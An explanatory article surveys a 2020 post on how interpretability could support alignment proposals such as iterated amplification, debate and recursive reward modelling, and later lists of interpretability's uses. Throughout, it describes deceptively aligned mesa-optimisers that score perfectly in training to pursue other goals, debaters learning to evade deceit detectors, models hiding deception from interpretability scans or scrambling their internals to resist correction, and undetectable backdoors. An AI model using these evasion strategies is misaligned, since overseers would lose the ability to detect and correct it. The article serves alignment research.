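# "How can Interpretability help Alignment?" (Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner, 2020)

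## Interpretability and the main alignment proposals before May 2020

*How can Interpretability help Alignment?*, a post that Robert Kirk, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Flo Dorner published on 28 May 2020, connects two areas of artificial intelligence research. Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that behave as people want; Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model computes and why it behaves as it does. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets a neural network's parameters, adjusting a very large number of them until the network's outputs score well. The developers end up with a system that works but no description of how.

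By 2020, alignment researchers had several concrete proposals for training powerful systems safely. The post discusses three of them (iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling) and mesa-optimisers, a problem that could undermine any of them. A day after the post appeared, Hubinger (2020) counted the same three proposals among the "major contenders" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

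### Training on tasks that people cannot judge

Training requires a signal that scores the model's outputs. People can provide that signal when the task is to label an image, but they cannot easily do so when the task is to set economic policy or manage the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough to judge the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that a system trained to maximise a measurable stand-in, such as user-reported satisfaction, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

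Christiano and colleagues' alternative is iterated amplification (also called "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA). A person who faces a hard question breaks it into subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together form the amplified system. Developers then train the model to produce the same answers on its own, a step called distillation, and the person uses the improved model in the next round. At the start the model answers at random, so the person in effect works alone. The model first learns to answer simple questions, then questions that need one layer of subquestions, and so on. Because it learns only to predict the final answer, it may solve the task very differently from the way the person broke it down. Christiano and colleagues counted this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means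 that an observer can learn little about the trained model's own reasoning from the human-readable steps. Their experiments used five toy puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person, so it remains unclear whether people can break down real tasks this way.

The amplified system can also judge and reward the model's outputs, instead of supplying answers for the model to copy. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer, the person or AI system that does the judging, may then reward the wrong behaviour even if it is more capable than the agent it oversees. This can happen when the agent uses information about its action that the overseer lacks. For example, if the agent defends a computer system, the overseer can see every bit that crosses the network and still miss the sequence that lets an attacker in. In informed oversight, the overseer knows enough about how the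 model reached its output to judge it well.

One obvious remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with its action. LessWrong's *informed oversight* notes a drawback, which is that the overseer must understand something about how the agent's mind works. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes an approach that doesn't require examining the agent's thought processes. The overseer needs only a method that occasionally catches forbidden actions, and it sets the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detection. If it catches one offence in a thousand, the penalty has to be roughly a thousand times the gain. But if the method never catches a certain kind of offence, that kind goes unpunished however large the penalty is.

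Debate uses competing agents instead of a cooperating team. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and training rewards each agent only for winning. The paper gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each agent has a reason to raise the one point that would defeat the other's case.

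The scheme depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds and both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues were clear that this is an analogy, and that human judges and trained networks might behave differently.

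Recursive reward modelling builds on reward modelling, in which developers train a model on human judgements to score an agent's behaviour, then use the scores to train the agent by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. It is recursive because, when the behaviour is too complex for people to judge unaided, agents already trained on simpler tasks help them evaluate the next agent. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose so that the user can give feedback. The original proposal also lists interpreting the next agent's internals as a form of help.

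Recursive reward modelling assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors by one helper agent would cause larger errors in the agent it helps to train. They regarded the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

### Mesa-optimisers

A good training signal does not guarantee a good model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. Sometimes the network it finds might also run a search, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective would be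 whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where all the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. Inner alignment is the problem of making a model's learned goal match the goal it was trained on. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what the designers intend.

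Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm and can't be settled by its behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser represents the training objective well enough to score highly on it, but only as a means to some other goal. Such a model could pass every behavioural test during training, so detecting it was a task for interpretability that testing alone could not do. The argument was theoretical, and they said that the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise were very poorly understood.

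### What researchers wanted from interpretability

Before turning to alignment, Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner wrote a companion post that sorted interpretability methods by five goals. Predicting behaviour means foreseeing what a model will do in a new situation, such as whether an agent in a simple simulated world will smash a vase. Assurance of properties is broader and means seeking a general guarantee, in the strongest case by formal proof. A weaker form of assurance traces a decision to the training examples that influenced it most. If those examples are unrelated to the decision, the model has probably learned a spurious correlation. Persuasion means convincing someone that the model has a property. Improving performance means using insight into a model to make it work better, and debugging means looking for places where the implementation departs from what its designers intended.

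The authors included persuasion as a warning. A method can produce attractive pictures that reassure a non-technical auditor even if the pictures hardly depend on the model's parameters. The authors suspected that this had already happened by accident with some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. For the same reason, they distrusted the feeling of understanding. Someone who understands a model should be able to use that understanding, for example to predict the model's behaviour or construct an input that fools it.

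They also thought that an interpretability method normally needs a human in the process. They did not count Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, as interpretability because it improves performance without helping anyone understand the model. But they allowed that AI agents acting on behalf of people, as in amplification or recursive reward modelling, might take the human's place. This exception is important for the proposals above because AI helpers do more and more of the judging in them.

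Chris Olah, who then led the Clarity team at OpenAI, had a more ambitious view. Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he based on long exchanges with Olah, but he cautioned that everything in it was his own interpretation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) He attributes to Olah four ways interpretability could help, in order of importance.

The first benefit is auditing. Before deploying a model, developers inspect what it learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard it and try again. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger said auditing has this benefit only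 if the model is not actively deceiving the tools. Auditing is therefore better suited to ordinary failures of learning than to deceptive alignment.

Olah also hoped for deliberate design, in which developers would build models from an understanding of why they work instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best. Somebody who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not see the danger in a bigger pile, but an engineer used to structural analysis would notice at once that nobody had done the analysis. Better understanding would probably also speed up AI progress in general, and Olah accepted this downside, betting that the gain for alignment would outweigh it.

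The third benefit is feedback on process. Training could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and coauthors had already seen the danger that a model trained to look right through an interpretability tool may come to fool the people who use the tool. In the same passage, Hubinger reported that the Clarity team was working on "model diffing", which systematically compares two models and describes their differences in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger thought it could help with informed oversight by letting an overseer follow how a model changes during training.

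The last benefit is what Olah called microscope AI. Developers would train a model purely to predict data, examine what it had learned, and leave people to act on that knowledge. Olah compared this with Google Translate, which gives users translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translation system. The attraction is that nobody has to deploy an agent. However, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and put more weight on the other three benefits. Hubinger thought that a group of developers with a large lead and very good tools might manage with microscopes for some time. One reader objected to Hubinger that a model that predicts Apple's share price accurately enough may have to search for solutions to the company's engineering problems, in which case the microscope would contain an optimiser.

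Each of these benefits depends on whether people can understand large models, and Olah was more optimistic about this than many alignment researchers. He expected that, with enough patience, people could turn a network into readable code, though perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. He had also found that stronger image classifiers tended to have clearer internal concepts. He guessed that this trend would continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay clear but become alien to humans. Hubinger suggested that an amplified overseer might still be able to understand them.

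### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's own research agenda gave interpretability a much more precise role. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops Paul Christiano's idea for making sure that a model never behaves unacceptably. Making an honest mistake and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n training inputs and will receive m inputs of the same kind in deployment. If the developers initially consider every failure rate equally likely (a uniform prior), the probability of at least one unacceptable act is m/(m + n + 1). After acceptable behaviour on a million training inputs, the risk is about 1% over ten thousand deployment inputs and about one half over a million. These estimates are favourable because they assume that deployment inputs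 are of the same kind as training inputs.

Adversarial training tries to do better by having an adversary hunt for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, so that training can penalise the model for them. But some inputs are impossible to construct in advance. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring contest. The model could recognise the factors easily, yet no adversary in 2019 could produce them, and somebody might publish them after deployment. Christiano therefore relaxed the adversary's task. It only has to describe a class of inputs, which he called a pseudo-input, without giving an example. In Hubinger's version the procedure runs as follows:

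1. An amplified version of the model M, in the simplest case a person who can consult M, acts as the adversary. It proposes a class of inputs, α, on which M seems particularly likely to do something unacceptable.
2. The amplified model then acts as the overseer and estimates two probabilities: that an input of class α will turn up in deployment, and that M will behave unacceptably if it does.
3. Training penalises M by the product of the two estimates.

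In symbols, the penalty is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\ x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

where x is an input drawn from deployment, α(x) means that x belongs to the proposed class, C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x, and P_M stands for the overseer's estimate. If the overseer expects one deployment input in a thousand to fall in the class and M to fail on half of those, the penalty is 0.0005. With accurate estimates the product can never exceed M's total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total when the class takes in every input on which M would fail. This is why the adversary looks for the class that makes the product as large as possible.

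Christiano's version had a yes-or-no penalty and needed rules to exclude unfair descriptions, such as the class of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone, because no model could pass on a class defined by its own failure. Hubinger's weighting greatly reduces the need for such rules, since a class that will almost never come up adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The overseer cannot find the second probability by running M on examples, because it has no examples from a class like the RSA-2048 one. It has to reason from M's internals: what M represents about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, and what objective it pursues if it runs a search. An overseer that cannot see these things should stay uncertain, which keeps the penalty high, so an opaque model does badly even if it is harmless. The scheme can succeed only if some model is capable, not too hard for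 training to find, and transparent enough for the overseer to become confident that it is safe. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and wrote that without suitable transparency methods the approach "seems to have little chance of working". Developers might make a model transparent enough by inspecting it after training, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing a more readable architecture, and Hubinger expected to need some combination of these.

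A misaligned model would be poor at overseeing itself, so Hubinger proposed building the overseer from an earlier version that developers still trust. If oversight only starts to fail after some number of training steps, the trusted version can search the later versions for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and the developers can retrain from just before it.

In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that penalising a model for looking unacceptable might only teach it to hide the problem. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the model is not trying to trick anyone, so developers face ordinary overfitting, in which training fits the check too closely. His reply assumes that the overseer can recognise the beginnings of deception inside a model,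 and in 2019 no tools could do this reliably.

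## What the May 2020 post argued

Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner expected interpretability to help alignment mainly by making other proposals work, so they asked what each proposal would need from an interpretability method.

### Questions and tasks

Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner began by separating research questions from tasks. An example of a research question is whether telling the truth is the best strategy in a debate game. Researchers have to answer it only once, so a method that takes a specialist months to apply may still be worth using. An example of a task is checking whether a given AI will let people switch it off. Somebody has to repeat the check for every new system, so the method must be fast and reliable. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, added that a safety technique that relies on slow inspection will lose out commercially to AI methods that do without it.

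One reader of *How can Interpretability help Alignment?* found the distinction between questions and tasks hard to follow, so an author restated it in the comments. Researchers answer a question once and then have the answer forever, whereas a task requires answering the same question repeatedly for different inputs. Interpretability tools help a researcher find the answer to a question, but for a task the tool may have to produce the answer itself. "Forever" is a little strong, since a finding about small models may not hold for much more capable ones.

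Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner also saw opportunities for theoretical work. A formal account of what it means to understand a program could help with open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code. Researchers could also work out what future interpretability methods might be able to do and where they would fail. Kirk and colleagues thought mainstream machine learning researchers neglected this kind of work, and considered their post an attempt at it.

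### Iterated amplification

Research questions about iterated amplification (IDA) include whether a particular form of distillation preserves alignment and whether amplification can make a system more capable without making it less aligned. Interpretability might give researchers useful intuitions, or even proofs, about what changes at each stage.

Each round requires checking that the distilled model behaves as its overseer would, or as its overseer wants. Kirk and colleagues proposed that an interpretability method might need to explain only what changed since the previous round, rather than each model in isolation. If developers trust the first model and confirm that every later change is harmless, they have grounds to trust the last model even if nobody fully understands it.

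This reasoning is only as good as the check at each link. Suppose that in each of 20 rounds there is a 2% chance that the check misses a harmful change, and that the rounds are independent. The chance of missing at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about 33%. To keep the total below 5%, the developers would need to bring the chance per round down to about 0.26%. A missed change also becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, so later checks have no reason to flag it. And if each change is too small to look alarming, twenty of them could still add up to a large one. Developers could guard against this by also comparing new models with much older ones, but the further apart two models are, the less the shortcut saves.

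It is also unclear what to compare. Each new model is supposed to match the amplified system, which includes a person. An interpretability tool can compare the new model with the old one, but it can't interpret the person. Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner acknowledged that understanding people is "a whole different subject" and that this might limit what interpretability can do for IDA. Successive models should also differ, because each round is meant to make the model more capable. A useful method would have to distinguish new skills from new motives, which is harder than listing changes.

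### Debate

Kirk and colleagues thought interpretability was less likely to settle the main research question about debate, which is whether the game rewards truth or only persuasion. They left that question to game theory and social science. They saw more promise in using interpretability during a debate to show the judge whether a debater is lying or presenting its evidence dishonestly.

One suggested tool was influence functions, a technique from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to estimate how a model's prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer the question directly, but at enormous cost. Influence functions start from the finished model instead and calculate what would happen if one example counted slightly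 more. The influence of training example z on the model's loss (its error) at a test case is

$$\text{influence} = -\,b^\top H^{-1} a$$

where a is the gradient of the loss on z (how that loss changes as each parameter changes) and b is the gradient of the loss on the test case. The vector a determines the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The matrix H, which describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters, determines how strongly the rest of the data resists that push. The vector b converts the resulting shift into a change in loss on the test case. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, gives the estimated effect of removing the example altogether.

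Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The actual changes closely matched the estimates. In another test, one training image of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise a different 7, because the model treated the two images as very different. Searching for similar-looking images would not have revealed this effect.

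*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses an easily interpreted score, which is positive when removing a training example would make the model less confident in its prediction. In a debate, the score would identify the training episodes that most encouraged the debater's current statement. Kirk and colleagues reasoned that the debater is more likely to be lying now if the most influential episode was one in which it lied and won.

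The inference has two weaknesses. If the debater got away with the lie, the judge missed it, so someone must have discovered it later. In practice, the developers would need a stock of debates on questions whose answers they already know. An old debate might also be influential because it covered the same topic, whether or not the debater is using the same trick.

There is also a mathematical gap, because the derivation assumes a fixed set of training examples and a model that has reached the single lowest point of its training loss. Koh and Liang found that the estimates remained useful for neural networks, which break the second assumption. A debater trained by reinforcement learning also breaks the first, because it learns from debates that its own earlier behaviour produced. Researchers were still working on this in October 2026. *RL-IF* (2026) concerns ways to track influence in such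 training, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) concerns the limits of doing so.

Kirk and colleagues also suggested watching the debater's internal activity, much as an MRI scan shows activity in a brain. If certain parts of the network become active when the debater lies, the judge could look for that activity. Both tools would be local methods, which explain a single decision, whereas global methods describe how a model reasons and represents the world in general. Kirk and colleagues thought local methods could be enough for debate, because the judge has to assess only the statements in front of it. If the judge is itself an AI, no person needs to understand the tool's output.

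Training could penalise a debater for trying to deceive, even though the debaters may not know the true answer themselves. Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner warned that the result depends heavily on how developers define "trying to be deceitful", and that the penalty might produce "just cleverer deceitful behaviour". The penalty discourages only the deceit that the detector catches, which favours the kinds it misses. Using the detector only to inform the judge would not remove the problem, because debaters are rewarded for winning and a debater whose lies go undetected will win more often.

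### Recursive reward modelling

The research questions for recursive reward modelling resemble those for IDA, but AI systems make up more of the process, so researchers can apply interpretability to more of it. They could examine how well the reward models capture human judgements in different settings. They could also compare successive reward models, as in IDA. Both sides of this comparison are networks, so researchers don't have to interpret a person. However, a reward model for novels should differ from one for grammar, so researchers would still have to separate expected differences from worrying ones.

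The more ambitious idea was to have a helper AI inspect the internal reasoning of the system in training and score that reasoning along with the behaviour. The score would be an interpretability-based training signal, a reward or penalty that depends on a model's internals. If this worked, it could catch a system that does the right thing for a bad reason before that reason leads to bad behaviour. People might never see the helper's findings, since they would feed straight into the reward.

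Kirk and colleagues didn't repeat their warning about cleverer deceit here, though it applies just as much. If a helper scores a system's reasoning thousands of times during training, the system has many chances to learn what scores well. And if nobody looks at the findings, people are less likely to notice when the scores stop reflecting the reasoning.

### Mesa-optimisers

Kirk and colleagues considered mesa-optimisers among the most convincing reasons to do interpretability research. They classed checking whether a given agent contains an unaligned mesa-optimiser as a task, and finding out whether a training process tends to produce them as a research question, which they were confident interpretability would help to answer. They recommended methods that examine the training process, such as influence functions and Loss Change Allocation, which measures how much each parameter contributed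 to the change in loss at each step. They also liked methods that work out a network's mechanism without running it, because these don't depend on how the agent behaves under observation.

They then claimed that "sufficiently strong and farsighted optimizers should not produce unaligned mesa-optimisers", because doing so would usually not be optimal in the long term. The optimiser here is the training process. If training could score a model on everything it would do after deployment, it would select against one that later pursued the wrong goal. But ordinary training can't do this. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that training selects a model for its outputs on the training data, not directly for the goal behind them.

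In their maze with red doors, for example, the agent that seeks doors and the one that seeks red things earn the same reward, so even a more powerful search could not distinguish them. Training may even favour the wrong goal if it takes less computation. Hubinger and colleagues compared this with evolution, which made people dislike pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

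A capable model can make the training score even less informative. In another of the post's examples, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two of five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A in both training episodes and to B in the rest. The misaligned agent therefore has a reason to earn perfect scores throughout training.

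Kirk and colleagues suggested that if interpretability helps to predict what models will do in new situations, developers or an automated training process could filter out some unaligned mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that when a training process selects models by their internals, it may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Building such a process might require another trained system, which would have the same problem.

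Kirk and colleagues gave two caveats to the argument. First, it assumes that the training process is already powerful. If the only alternatives are weak models that do no internal search, an unaligned mesa-optimiser may handle new situations better than they do, and selecting for good performance would favour it.

The other caveat was that filtering could backfire. If a filter removes the milder unaligned models and misses the most malicious ones, it makes the malicious ones more likely to be chosen. Suppose there are 100 candidate models. Eighty are aligned and do no harm, 15 are mildly misaligned and would each do harm h, and 5 are severely misaligned, would each do harm H, and cannot be detected. The developers deploy one of the candidates at random. If a filter first removes 12 of the 15 mild cases, 88 candidates remain, and the expected harm goes up only if

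$$\frac{3h + 5H}{88} > \frac{15h + 5H}{100}$$

which simplifies to H > 17h. If a severe failure is ten times as bad as a mild one, filtering reduces the expected harm from 0.65h to about 0.60h. If it is a hundred times as bad, the expected harm rises from 5.15h to about 5.72h. In both cases the chance of deploying a misaligned model falls from 20% to about 9%, so developers who count only the number of failures would think the filter had worked.

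The threshold stays at 17 however many mild cases the filter removes, because removing any candidate that is less harmful than average raises the average harm of the rest. A ratio of 17 is easy to exceed if the mild failure is an annoying product and the severe one is a catastrophe. Still, the chance of a severe case in this example rises only from 5% to 5.7%. The result also depends on the developers continuing despite the misaligned models they find. If finding a dozen led them to stop or to change how they train, the filter would have done far more good than calculated here.

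### Audits and a better science of machine learning

Kirk and colleagues briefly discussed two uses of interpretability that aren't part of a particular proposal. The first was auditing finished models. They objected that an audit gives developers no next step except to train another model and hope for a better result. That might be enough if misaligned models are rare and retraining is quick, but they considered this unlikely.

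The objection is strong when aligned models are rare. If only 10 of 100 training runs produce an aligned model, and an audit passes all 10 but catches 90% of the misaligned models, nine misaligned models will also pass, so nearly half of the models that pass will be misaligned. The objection is weaker if an audit also shows which part of training caused a fault, because the developer can then change that part. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah also hoped to audit continually as systems became more capable, which would catch some problems before an expensive final training run.

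The other use was to turn machine learning into a field that tries to understand its models, as Olah hoped to do. At the time, researchers mostly earned jobs and promotions through papers that set benchmark records. Olah had founded Distill, a journal where researchers could earn academic credit for explaining and visualising models, and hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to tracing circuits and pathways. Kirk and colleagues thought this reform was unlikely to succeed but would do a lot of good if it did.

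### The authors' conclusions

The post ends with five patterns. One is that proposals that work in rounds, such as IDA and recursive reward modelling, could use methods that compare models, which may be easier to build than methods that explain a single model. Another is that most proposals, except debate, need a global view of a model's reasoning. Global methods will probably be harder to create but more useful. These two patterns are somewhat in tension, because a comparison saves work only if it can skip everything that stayed the same, yet it must cover every change that matters, wherever in the network it occurs.

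The authors also concluded that interpretability could push a model toward alignment during training, in some cases without a person seeing the results. This was a change from their companion post, *what is interpretability*, which had treated human involvement as the norm. They admitted that the boundary of what counts as interpretability was blurry, and thought the work was worth doing whatever it was called.

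The post also argued that research proposals stand to gain more from interpretability when researchers can already try them out with machine learning tools, because interpretability methods then have trained models to examine.

Finally, most proposals involve agents, and researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, so Kirk and colleagues called for more work on interpreting these agents and their training. They expected AGI to resemble reinforcement learning more than supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, though they didn't assume it would come from reinforcement learning. Interpretability tools would have to account for the path an agent's training took, which affects what it learns, and for parts that nobody trained, such as a hand-written search procedure, which some agents combine with a network. The companion post had mentioned other obstacles,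 including that researchers often don't know the best behaviour and so have nothing to compare the agent's behaviour with.

The Alignment Newsletter issue that covered the post also summarised a study that suggested how immature this area was. Akanksha Atrey and colleagues studied saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. They looked at 46 claims in 11 papers and found that only 7% had support from additional or more direct evidence. In Breakout, for example, agents often tunnel through a wall of bricks, and the maps seemed to show them attending to the tunnel. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the paddle or the ball, the highlighting at the tunnel disappeared.

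Kirk and colleagues wanted their analysis to help researchers choose projects. Someone who thinks debate is the most promising alignment proposal should prefer interpretability work that helps debate, and expectations about when advanced AI will arrive affect which proposal matters most. Researchers should also ask whether mainstream researchers will do the work anyway. In 2020 Kirk and colleagues saw little mainstream research on interpreting reinforcement learning agents or on methods meant to keep working as AI systems become stronger.

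### Reception

A commenter asked whether persuading reinforcement learning researchers to do this work would be more effective than alignment researchers doing it themselves, and mentioned that DeepMind's safety team was already doing some. One of the authors agreed that such work was growing, but described the field as very new. The author thought persuading others was much the same problem as getting machine learning researchers in general to care about safety.

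Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the newsletter, liked its general direction and expected interpretability to be necessary for inner alignment, but thought more concrete ideas would be easier for others to build on. The criticism is fair. The section on IDA doesn't describe what a comparison between two models would show or how often it could be wrong. Over 20 rounds, a 2% miss rate per round gives a 33% risk of at least one miss, while a 0.2% rate gives a 4% risk. The post also proposes no experiment to test whether penalising deceit makes a debater more honest or harder to catch.

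## Later lists of ways interpretability could help, 2020 to 2026

Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals for building advanced AI came out soon after the post. Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner had asked how interpretability could help each proposal, whereas Hubinger evaluated the proposals themselves. He judged each on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness: whether a leading developer could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Kirk and colleagues said little about competitiveness, though a method that isn't competitive may never be used. Microscope AI, for example, looks good on alignment but may not be competitive.

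Nine of the eleven proposals have interpretability, or something that depends on it, in their names. Three add transparency tools (Hubinger's term for interpretability methods), one to reinforcement learning, one to debate and one to reward modelling without helper agents. Five use relaxed adversarial training, four of them with some form of amplification and one with recursive reward modelling. The ninth is microscope AI. The other two are amplification with intermittent oversight, in which the overseer inspects the model at intervals during training, and STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on scientific and technical problems. In 2022 the researcher Evan Murphy went through the overview and concluded that all eleven need transparency tools to be viable, and that existing technology could not give much confidence in the inner alignment of any of them.

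For debate, Kirk and colleagues wanted to show the judge whether a debater was lying, whereas Hubinger would let each debater inspect the other's internals and point out what it found. Each debater has a strong reason to search thoroughly, but it also has a reason to present harmless activity as suspicious, so the judge still needs some way to check the claims.

Hubinger's overview is less useful to someone choosing an interpretability project. It doesn't separate questions from tasks or local methods from global ones, and it mostly assumes that good tools will exist.

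### Nanda's longlist

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) gathered 19 arguments for interpretability that were in circulation. Nanda spent one to three hours on the list, which has no particular structure and a good deal of overlap. Only a few entries cover the routes from the 2020 post, including informed oversight, human feedback that rewards a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, and putting interpretability tools in the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise.

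Many of the new entries would help by influencing what people and institutions do. If rival developers could inspect each other's systems, they could trust each other more easily. Regulators could require audits, and companies might come to expect an inspection before any release. A real example of a model that seems aligned but is secretly deceptive could persuade sceptics, or help developers agree to slow down. Other entries concern forecasting, such as predicting whether a model will gain an ability suddenly as it grows. But debate and the idea of comparing successive models are missing.

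A small discussion group scored each entry out of ten. These are some of the places in the resulting order:

- 1st: speeding up alignment research in general, by showing why a model gives a misaligned answer
- 2nd: auditing a model for deception
- 3rd: auditing a trained model for any misalignment
- 4th: finding evidence for or against predicted dangers
- 5th: informed oversight
- 6th: noticing misalignment during training and intervening
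- 13th: interpretability tools in the loss function
- 17th: microscope AI
- 18th: regulation
- 19th: cooperation between developers

Nanda called these scores very off-the-cuff, so they are weak evidence of which route is best. But they show how far opinion in one group had moved from the 2020 post, which gave auditing a few sceptical lines. Auditing for deception may have scored well because it can work with an incomplete tool. A developer who understands only scattered parts of a network cannot certify the whole network, but might still find a mechanism for deceiving people.

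### Auditing a model or training it against the tools

The general audit, ranked third, was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Nanda was keen on auditing finished models and doubted that anyone could use an interpretability tool in training without breaking the tool. Others in the group took the opposite view.

Nanda argued that ordinary training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how its thoughts look from the inside. A very sophisticated deceptive model might therefore have flawless outputs and still be easy to catch with a tool it has never had to fool. Nanda compared this with being watched by aliens who can read minds. A person who knew about them would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that their instruments would miss. Once developers train against the tool, the model gets the missing feedback and the tool loses this advantage.

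The other side replied that hiding might not be so hard. A model that expects a scan could get into the habit of acting on stored conclusions without thinking about them. In rare moments of deception, it could prepare conclusions that lead to harmful actions later, so a scan at the time of the action would find nothing deceptive. If audits can fail this way, it is better to prevent deceivers from developing at all. A sophisticated deceiver could fool an interpretability tool used in the loss function, but training would first have to produce an unsophisticated one, which the tool would detect and penalise.

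The choice can be put in numbers. Suppose that 100 training runs would produce 60 honest models, 38 deceptive models that the tool catches and 2 that it misses. If developers discard every model the tool flags, 2 of the 62 that remain are deceptive, or about 3.2%. Now suppose they train against the tool until all 100 pass. Some share q of the 38 learn to hide their deception and the rest become honest. Training gives the lower risk only if

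$$\frac{2 + 38q}{100} < \frac{2}{62}$$

which means that q must also be below about 3.2%. Training has to make more than 30 models honest for each one it teaches to hide. But the comparison changes if honest models are rare. With 6 honest models, 92 that the tool catches and 2 that it misses, a quarter of the models that survive an audit are deceptive, and training is safer as long as fewer than a quarter of the 92 learn to hide. Discarding is also expensive in this case, since developers need 12.5 runs on average for each model that passes.

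The disagreement is therefore partly about how often ordinary training goes wrong, which nobody in the group could know. The sixth item on the list is an intermediate option, in which developers inspect a model early in training and stop the run if it looks bad. The tool provides no gradient to indicate which internal changes would make the model pass, and each failed attempt costs less than training a model to completion.

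Researchers are still working on ways to use interpretability in training. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an approach that the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, hopes will work. Developers would track the structure a model gains during training and use it to improve a formula-like estimator of the model's behaviour. Given a description of the inputs the model will meet, the estimator would predict a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would then train the model to lower that prediction. As in relaxed adversarial training, they wouldn't need an example of the failure. But this training will exploit any error in the estimate, so the estimator has to stay accurate for models trained to score low.

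### Best cases and a critique

In May 2022 Murphy described seven best-case outcomes for interpretability research, ordered roughly from the most ambitious to the most attainable, and assessed each with Hubinger's four questions. The first is a full understanding of any neural network within a reasonably short time. The second is a reliable way to detect mesa-optimisers and identify their goals. Most of the benefits are for inner alignment, which he considered the hardest part of the problem. He stressed that interpretability always has to be combined with another proposal. Murphy's analysis gives researchers clearer targets than the 2020 post does, but less advice on which methods would reach them.

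Murphy also explained why even well-funded research might fall short. A lie detector that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough when one missed lie could be catastrophic. A friendly AI might scramble its own internal activity to stop anyone from finding its goals and changing them. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that no efficient inspection will find.

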